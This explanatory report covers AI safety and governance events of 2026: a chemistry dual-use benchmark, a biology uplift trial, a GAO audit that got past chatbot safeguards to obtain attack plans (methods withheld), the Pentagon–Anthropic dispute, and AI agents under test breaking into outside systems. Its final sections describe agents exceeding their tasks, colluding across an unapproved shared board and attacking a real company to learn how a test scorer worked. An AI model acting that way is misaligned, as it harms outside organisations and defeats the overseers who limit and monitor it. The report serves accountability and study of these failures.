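Some chemical processes can make both useful and harmful substances, so a filter that blocked every dangerous process would also block a lot of ordinary work. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, tests how models handle this ambiguity. Scale developed it with CAISSI, the US government's model-testing centre, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it contains 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

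Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly, while the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, chance would move a model's score by only about four percentage points either way, so the best models' lead is probably not luck.

These scores measure what the models know. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the company also wanted to study how much the models help novices, but FedScoop reports no comparison with novices working without a model. A model that scores 67% could help a lot if the user can spot its wrong answers, but very little otherwise.

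The models' judgement of risk was a clearer problem. Their ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings, and they usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dual-use. A model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists, but Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and they found no such pattern.

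If a model already recognises a risky question but answers it anyway, teaching it to recognise more such questions will not be enough. The developer also has to make the model use that recognition when deciding whether to answer, or add a separate classifier to make that decision.

Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders cannot check whether the experts' risk ratings were sensible. This is a serious limitation because the main finding is that models disagree with those ratings. Scale also hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, which gives it a reason to present its first one as a success.

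### What a chatbot adds in a laboratory

Even a correct answer helps only someone who can follow it in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI models help beginners do difficult biology in a real laboratory.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus, and together they modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of the participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

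Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out which materials to request. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

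That result does not rule out a benefit from the models, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models gave modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the successful people with models finished about six days sooner. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this calculation only after the trial, and the range includes no benefit.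 But it suggests that a very large benefit, such as a fivefold increase, is unlikely for beginners using those models.

The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong when people asked for help assembling DNA. A beginner is unlikely to notice such errors. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. During the trial, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

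The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, so it had an interest in the result. But it had no authority over the design. The researchers also chose a main outcome early, and samples were assessed blind, which left little room to favour one group.

### Why the trial cannot settle the question for newer models

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By December 2026 developers had released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues had already pointed to specialised biology tools that made fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Such mistakes had been one of the main obstacles in the DNA task, so a model that gets the sequences right might help a beginner considerably more. People are also getting better at using AI, and software that controls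 laboratory equipment could take over some of the manual work.

None of this proves that newer models give beginners a large advantage. Better answers do not replace practice at keeping cells free of contamination, and the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It also applies only to beginners. A trained biologist can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, and so might gain more from the same model.

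To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a new trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in 2025. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, by which time developers had replaced several of the models. A government that waits for laboratory evidence on each model will always be judging an old one, so it has to combine occasional trials with quicker, less realistic tests.

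### The covert audit

The laboratory trial removed the classifiers, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, tested chatbots with their usual safeguards on. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the developers. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid.

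GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that the prompts triggered safeguards, such as refusals, on all four chatbots, but that the investigators got past them every time. GAO withheld the prompts and methods, and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

To judge the plans, the investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts. The experts confirmed that the explosives would work and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO called the plans "largely viable". But they contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The investigators did not test every instruction, and they changed some checks for safety reasons.

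MeriTalk reports that the investigators also added material to the plans from outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from everything else. GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information someone could use in an attack. Both statements can be true, but readers cannot tell how much of the plans came from the chatbots.

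Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift because it had no comparison with people working without a model. GAO admitted that the information was not new and agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The lack of such a measurement weakens GAO's claim that the chatbots did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

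Anthropic's objection does not excuse the answers. OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse when a user appears to have illegal intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. A chatbot that helps plan a bombing fails that standard, whether or not the user could have found the same facts in a library.

All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI reran the prompts behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more often. It also said that three of the original responses had broken its policies and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. GAO did not verify these results. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it moderates accounts according to risk and that it considers GAO's paid American accounts less risky than free or foreign ones. That is a weak defence, since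 an attacker in the United States could buy the same kind of account.

In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep its methods from the public, but a developer has to find a weakness before it can fix it. GAO and Anthropic could solve this by agreeing on what GAO can safely share in private, much as Anthropic did with the NNSA.

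### What four tests can show

In spring 2026 the investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards once, which shows that the safeguards could fail but very little about how often they would. With one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. Combining the four tests raises the lower end to about 40%, but only if the chatbots and scenarios were equally difficult, which nobody knows. GAO agreed that it had run too few tests for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the companies.

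Kevin Walsh, a GAO official, said one company had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts by the response they received. About a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third got a suggestion of something less harmful. An attacker needs only a few useful answers, so there could still be a risk even if the company could reasonably consider this a good record. If each of 300 requests had an independent 1% chance of getting a useful answer, the chance of at least one success would be 95% (1 − 0.99^300).

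The calculation shows why a company should act on repeated suspicious requests as well as refuse each one, although real requests are not independent, because a person learns from each refusal. Stopping the same user after 30 requests would have reduced the calculated chance of at least one success to 26%. The audit found little sign of such action. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

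GAO made no recommendations because it had examined private companies' products, not a government agency. Hassan, who was due to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, promised an early hearing on AI safety. She wanted stronger safeguards before release and a requirement that companies report illegal activity to law enforcement. Such a requirement might have led police to someone making hundreds of requests about an attack. But companies would need to review conversations carefully before reporting them. Most flags on nuclear questions could easily be false alarms, in which case automatic reports would mostly give police the names of students, journalists and other harmless users.

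## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also buys frontier models. From autumn 2025 it pressed Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal weapons that operate without human control. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

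### How a usage policy works in a defence contract

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a product. The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies had to accept the policy too. If someone broke it, Anthropic would have to find out before it could object or try to end the arrangement.

Anthropic would have had little chance of finding out if the Pentagon had broken either of the two bans. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or switch off a model after delivering it. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic had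 no technical means of enforcing the bans, so it relied on the customer's promise to follow them.

By January 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for the Pentagon to allow offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon had not treated the remaining limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

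A ban in a contract is different from a refusal that a developer trains into a model. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work. Deleting the two bans from the Pentagon's contract would not have guaranteed that Claude would guide a weapon when asked, or do it well.

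The Pentagon wanted to replace the list of forbidden uses with a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". The law would then have been the only limit, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would have judged day to day what it allowed. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

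### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the ban on surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst might need days to reconstruct one person's movements and friendships from those records, but a model could do it for millions of people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

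Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to WFMD. His reply does not address Amodei's point about surveillance that the law does not clearly forbid.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Anthropic objected to using Claude this way because it believed the model could not yet do it reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. American law does not ban such weapons outright. Pentagon directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Parnell said the Pentagon did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement.

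The Pentagon denied wanting either use, so the dispute was largely about who would decide which uses to allow. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, Anthropic's offer had a serious flaw, because a commander facing incoming missiles may have only minutes to act.

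Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what the executive's concern was. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

The Pentagon later described the restrictions as broader. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Lin's account of the negotiations mentions only the two bans. Michael may have meant Anthropic's commercial policy, which had more restrictions, but it had not insisted on that policy for the Pentagon.

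### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

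On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth both allowed the Pentagon up to six months to change suppliers.

The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global market in information technology would let enemies tamper with military systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer law, section 4713, dates from 2018 and has a broader definition.

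In a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company had become hostile through its statements to the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum, he emailed Amodei a new contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here." By April the NSA was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

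### What the label did to other contractors

Hegseth's announcement went much further than section 3252 allows. That law covers national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons, and some of the technology that goes into them. Under his announcement, a company that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll.

The narrower ban under section 4713 is still hard to apply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the usual contract clause forbids contractors to use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that covers accounting software built on Claude, or another supplier's tool that contains Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether because checking every program would cost more.

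The effects also reached civilian work. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The NNSA, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, ordered the company to stop work. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about the relationship, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

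Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, so the company did not suffer a general collapse. But its success elsewhere did not cover the costs of a small contractor that had to rebuild its software.

### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded its authority under the procurement laws. The challenge under section 4713 went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while Lin heard the other case in San Francisco.

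On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought her order did not affect the other designation. The D.C. Circuit left that designation in force on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

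The two final rulings turned partly on the wording of the laws.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

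Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech. Her evidence included the fact that the government acted one day after Amodei's public refusal, and a memorandum in which Michael attributed the rise in risk largely to Anthropic's dealings with the press. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. But it had also told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract, so Lin reasoned that accepting the terms would not have protected Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

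In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that section 4713 requires no bad motive. On his reading, Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. He also accepted that Hegseth could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing each use, and could act before hearing from the company. On free speech, the majority pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and had ended the relationship only over the contract.

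The rulings on the two definitions are compatible. The statute Lin applied required a bad motive, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that she could reasonably find none. The rulings on speech are harder to reconcile, though Lin was also judging the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. A contract dispute can explain why a customer stops buying a product, but not why it forbids its other suppliers to buy that product for unrelated work.

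Katsas's reading is weak on the facts as well as too broad. The two disputed bans were contract terms and did not have to be trained into Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on refusals that Anthropic had since resolved, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The same reasoning could apply to every developer, since they all decide through training what their models will refuse. National Law Review adds that it could apply to any software company able to push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented for a similar reason, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it.

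Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under section 4713 while Lin's ruling blocked the wider measures.

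### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the contract extracts that OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term in early March prohibiting intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. In February, xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

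OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on what law and policy require. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limit. The limit still adds little to what the Pentagon's rules already prohibited, whereas Anthropic's would have applied even to weapons those rules allowed.

OpenAI, however, kept more technical control. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards and involves staff with security clearances, while Anthropic had delivered a model it could neither monitor nor change. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, but his criticism had some basis, because outsiders could not check how the safeguards worked on classified systems. OpenAI's arrangement also shows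 that the D.C. Circuit's reading could lead to an odd result, because if the ability to change a model makes its supplier a risk, OpenAI arguably poses a greater risk than Anthropic did.

### Who should decide on military uses

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a defence budget, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's directors. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military an essential product while keeping control over its lawful uses. Armed forces that depended on several such suppliers might have to plan around each company's own list of forbidden operations.

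This is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. But the argument does not justify forcing a company to sell or punishing its other customers. A democracy normally lets a business turn down work, and a supplier that states its conditions before signing does not take any decision away from the government.

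Anthropic's argument that law lags behind capability is strongest on surveillance. Congress wrote much of the relevant law when analysing everyone's records would have taken an impossible number of staff. Until the law is updated, "lawful" uses may include some that many voters would reject. An executive department's policy is also a weaker form of democratic consent than an act of Congress, because the same officials who want to use a weapon can change the policy on it.

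A supplier's conditions are still a poor substitute for legislation. The Pentagon avoided Anthropic's conditions by turning to OpenAI, and a company can drop its conditions when it needs the money. Congress could limit both uses by law, which would bind every supplier and administration until a later Congress changed the limits.

### Testing reliability and governability

Both sides argued about Claude's reliability. Anthropic feared that it would choose the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse an order. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refusals in the appeal record involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Even rare refusals matter in long tasks. If a model had a 2% chance of refusing each lawful step, independent of the other steps, a 30-step operation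 would have a 45% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98^30).

The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, address both worries. A reliable system must have well-defined uses and be tested for safety and effectiveness within them. A governable system must let people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A clause allowing all lawful uses does not give testers a well-defined use, since testing a model on summarising intelligence reports does not establish whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer.

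According to Lin, cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the department approves it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. A delivered model stays the same until the customer replaces it, although Michael had warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data. Test results therefore remain useful for that version as long as its tools and instructions also stay the same.

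Testers could measure refusals by giving the model a large set of lawful military tasks and counting how many it declines. Targeting errors are harder to measure because the acceptable rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon chooses the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. Real enemies also use decoys and disguises that the trials may not include.

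Governability requires tests of the operators as well as the model. Testers could insert wrong recommendations and count how many the operators reject, since an officer who approves every target in two seconds provides very little human control. They could also cut the radio link to see whether the system stops safely, and time how long it takes to stop when ordered. The Pentagon's operational test office, which reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, could run such tests for weapons programmes, though Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

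Michael's most serious fear is that a developer might secretly train a model to fail under particular conditions. Ordinary tests cannot rule this out, because testers would find the fault only if they happened to reproduce those conditions. Changing suppliers does not remove the danger either, since the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Keeping a second company's tested model ready would help more, because a commander could carry on if the first model failed or refused, and neither company would have a veto.

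## Break-ins by AI agents under test, and who was told

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website while researching what the country spends on medicine. Nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI learned of the break-in by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian law let the company decide whether to report such an incident, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. Agents run by Anthropic, Google and AISI also acted against outside organisations during tests that year.

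### What the agent did to the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, ran a website where researchers could look up Medicare totals. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it got past the Medicare website's restrictions and opened non-public files.

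OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. Australian ministers said that the portal held only statistics, and Arab48, citing the Associated Press, reports that the information the agent obtained later became public. The damage was therefore small, but the test file is still worrying because it shows that the agent could change the server.

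According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the agent's visits to three other government sites, including the Institute's, "entirely normal" and said it had reached only public information. He may have been right about what the agent obtained, but the documents released in November describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute, which is not normal use of a website.

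The government had not noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Eighty-three days before the first email

OpenAI found the breach only because it went looking for similar behaviour after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even if only one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce ten.

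The team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. Altman's security team knew about the breach by then, though Altman himself may not have.

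The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address the public uses to report flaws. Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began checking it properly on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September, when they also alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of GCHQ. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told the public from New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

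OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology on 6 October to a parliamentary committee, where Anthropic also appeared. Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't.

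### What the inquiries concluded and what Australia changed

Two inquiries have dealt with the breach. The parliamentary committee, which both main parties support, sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in the country. That could give Australia some bargaining power, since companies were considering training frontier models there, but a company that trained elsewhere could ignore the condition.

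The government's own "rapid review" produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November. He did not publish the findings behind them. Services Australia, which had missed both the break-in and the email, helped conduct the review. Without the findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the review was too lenient on the agency.

Press reports often describe the recommendations as firmer than they are. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several. One is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is that officials should explore changes to the criminal law, including making it an offence for a company that develops a harmful model to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

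Albanese went further than the review's wording and promised a new regulator that could impose large penalties. Developers would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards. The government planned to put these duties into a bill in early 2027, but cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* reported that the government had given no date for them to take effect. National standards due by the end of 2026 were meant to set out how companies should notify the government.

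By early December, Australia had changed its plans more than its law. The clearest practical change was to the portal, an old system. The government has switched it off for good and is moving the public data to a newer site, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*. The review also called for agencies to shut down or separate other systems that do not need an internet connection. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* on cyber security warns agencies that frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. Removing such systems protects against every company's agents and against human criminals.

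OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the Associated Press reports that this is unclear. The police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that no crime occurred. The law is also hard to apply here. Australia's Criminal Code, for example, makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence for someone who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not know what the agent was doing until weeks later, and an agent cannot stand trial.

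A failure-to-prevent offence would avoid this problem. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty even if its managers did not know about the bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The hard part for AI would be deciding which precautions were reasonable for a kind of accident nobody had dealt with before.

### Hugging Face and the other break-ins

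The attack that prompted OpenAI's search was much larger. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

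METR, the non-profit testing organisation, also investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. With that many messages, no human supervisor could have followed the agents' plans as they developed. The 700 agents did not fail independently, since one agent could pass an idea to all the others.

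METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the program that scored their results worked, more than to steal the answers. If METR is right, the agents attacked a real company to do better in a test, without trying to harm it. This fits AISI's finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Such behaviour is also hard to prevent by telling a model not to be malicious, and the motive made little difference to Hugging Face.

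On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations, in some cases as early as April, during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python code, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief Ukrainian news report, says that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cyber test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April.

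| Incident | Cause | Delay before disclosure | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal, June | An agent without the usual safeguards went beyond its research task | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency, 97 until the public knew | Services Australia |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July | Agents got out of a cyber test | The victim announced it three days after the attack ended | Hugging Face |
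| Anthropic, from April | Wrongly configured tests | Three to four months for the earliest | Three organisations, and 15 systems that ran the package |
| Google, May | A model got out of a cyber test | Unclear | Three companies |

The delays run from the break-in to its disclosure, so they include any time before the developer knew about the break-in. The delay was shortest in the one case where the victim noticed the attack and announced it.

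### How a realistic test endangers outsiders

AISI, a government institute, made a similar mistake. From 25 to 28 July, it ran agents 122 times with live internet access and their safeguards off. In ten of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, some against real people and organisations.

That is 8% of the runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If 8% is right, ten runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action (1 − 0.918^10). The rate does not apply to ordinary customers, who use models with safeguards on. The 19 actions were concentrated in ten runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18. A monitor that stopped each run after its first unsanctioned action would have prevented nine of the 19.

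AISI had good reasons to want a realistic test. Its simulated networks lack many features of real ones, and an agent had already recognised AISI in one of its closed tests. The most informative test would therefore use the real internet and a model with its safeguards off, but this combination leaves little to stop the agent if it goes wrong.

Testers normally rely on isolation to make this safe. But a test of hacking ability gives the agent a reason to look for weak points, and the isolation itself may have some. A more capable model is more likely to find them. An agent that has been working on fictional companies may also treat a real one as part of the exercise.

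The Medicare case shows that even a harmless task can lead to a break-in. The agent was looking up health spending, and OpenAI says its models were trying to answer questions about Australia. If training rewards correct answers and an answer is on a page with restricted access, the agent may learn to bypass the restriction. Isolating only hacking tests is therefore not enough to protect outsiders.

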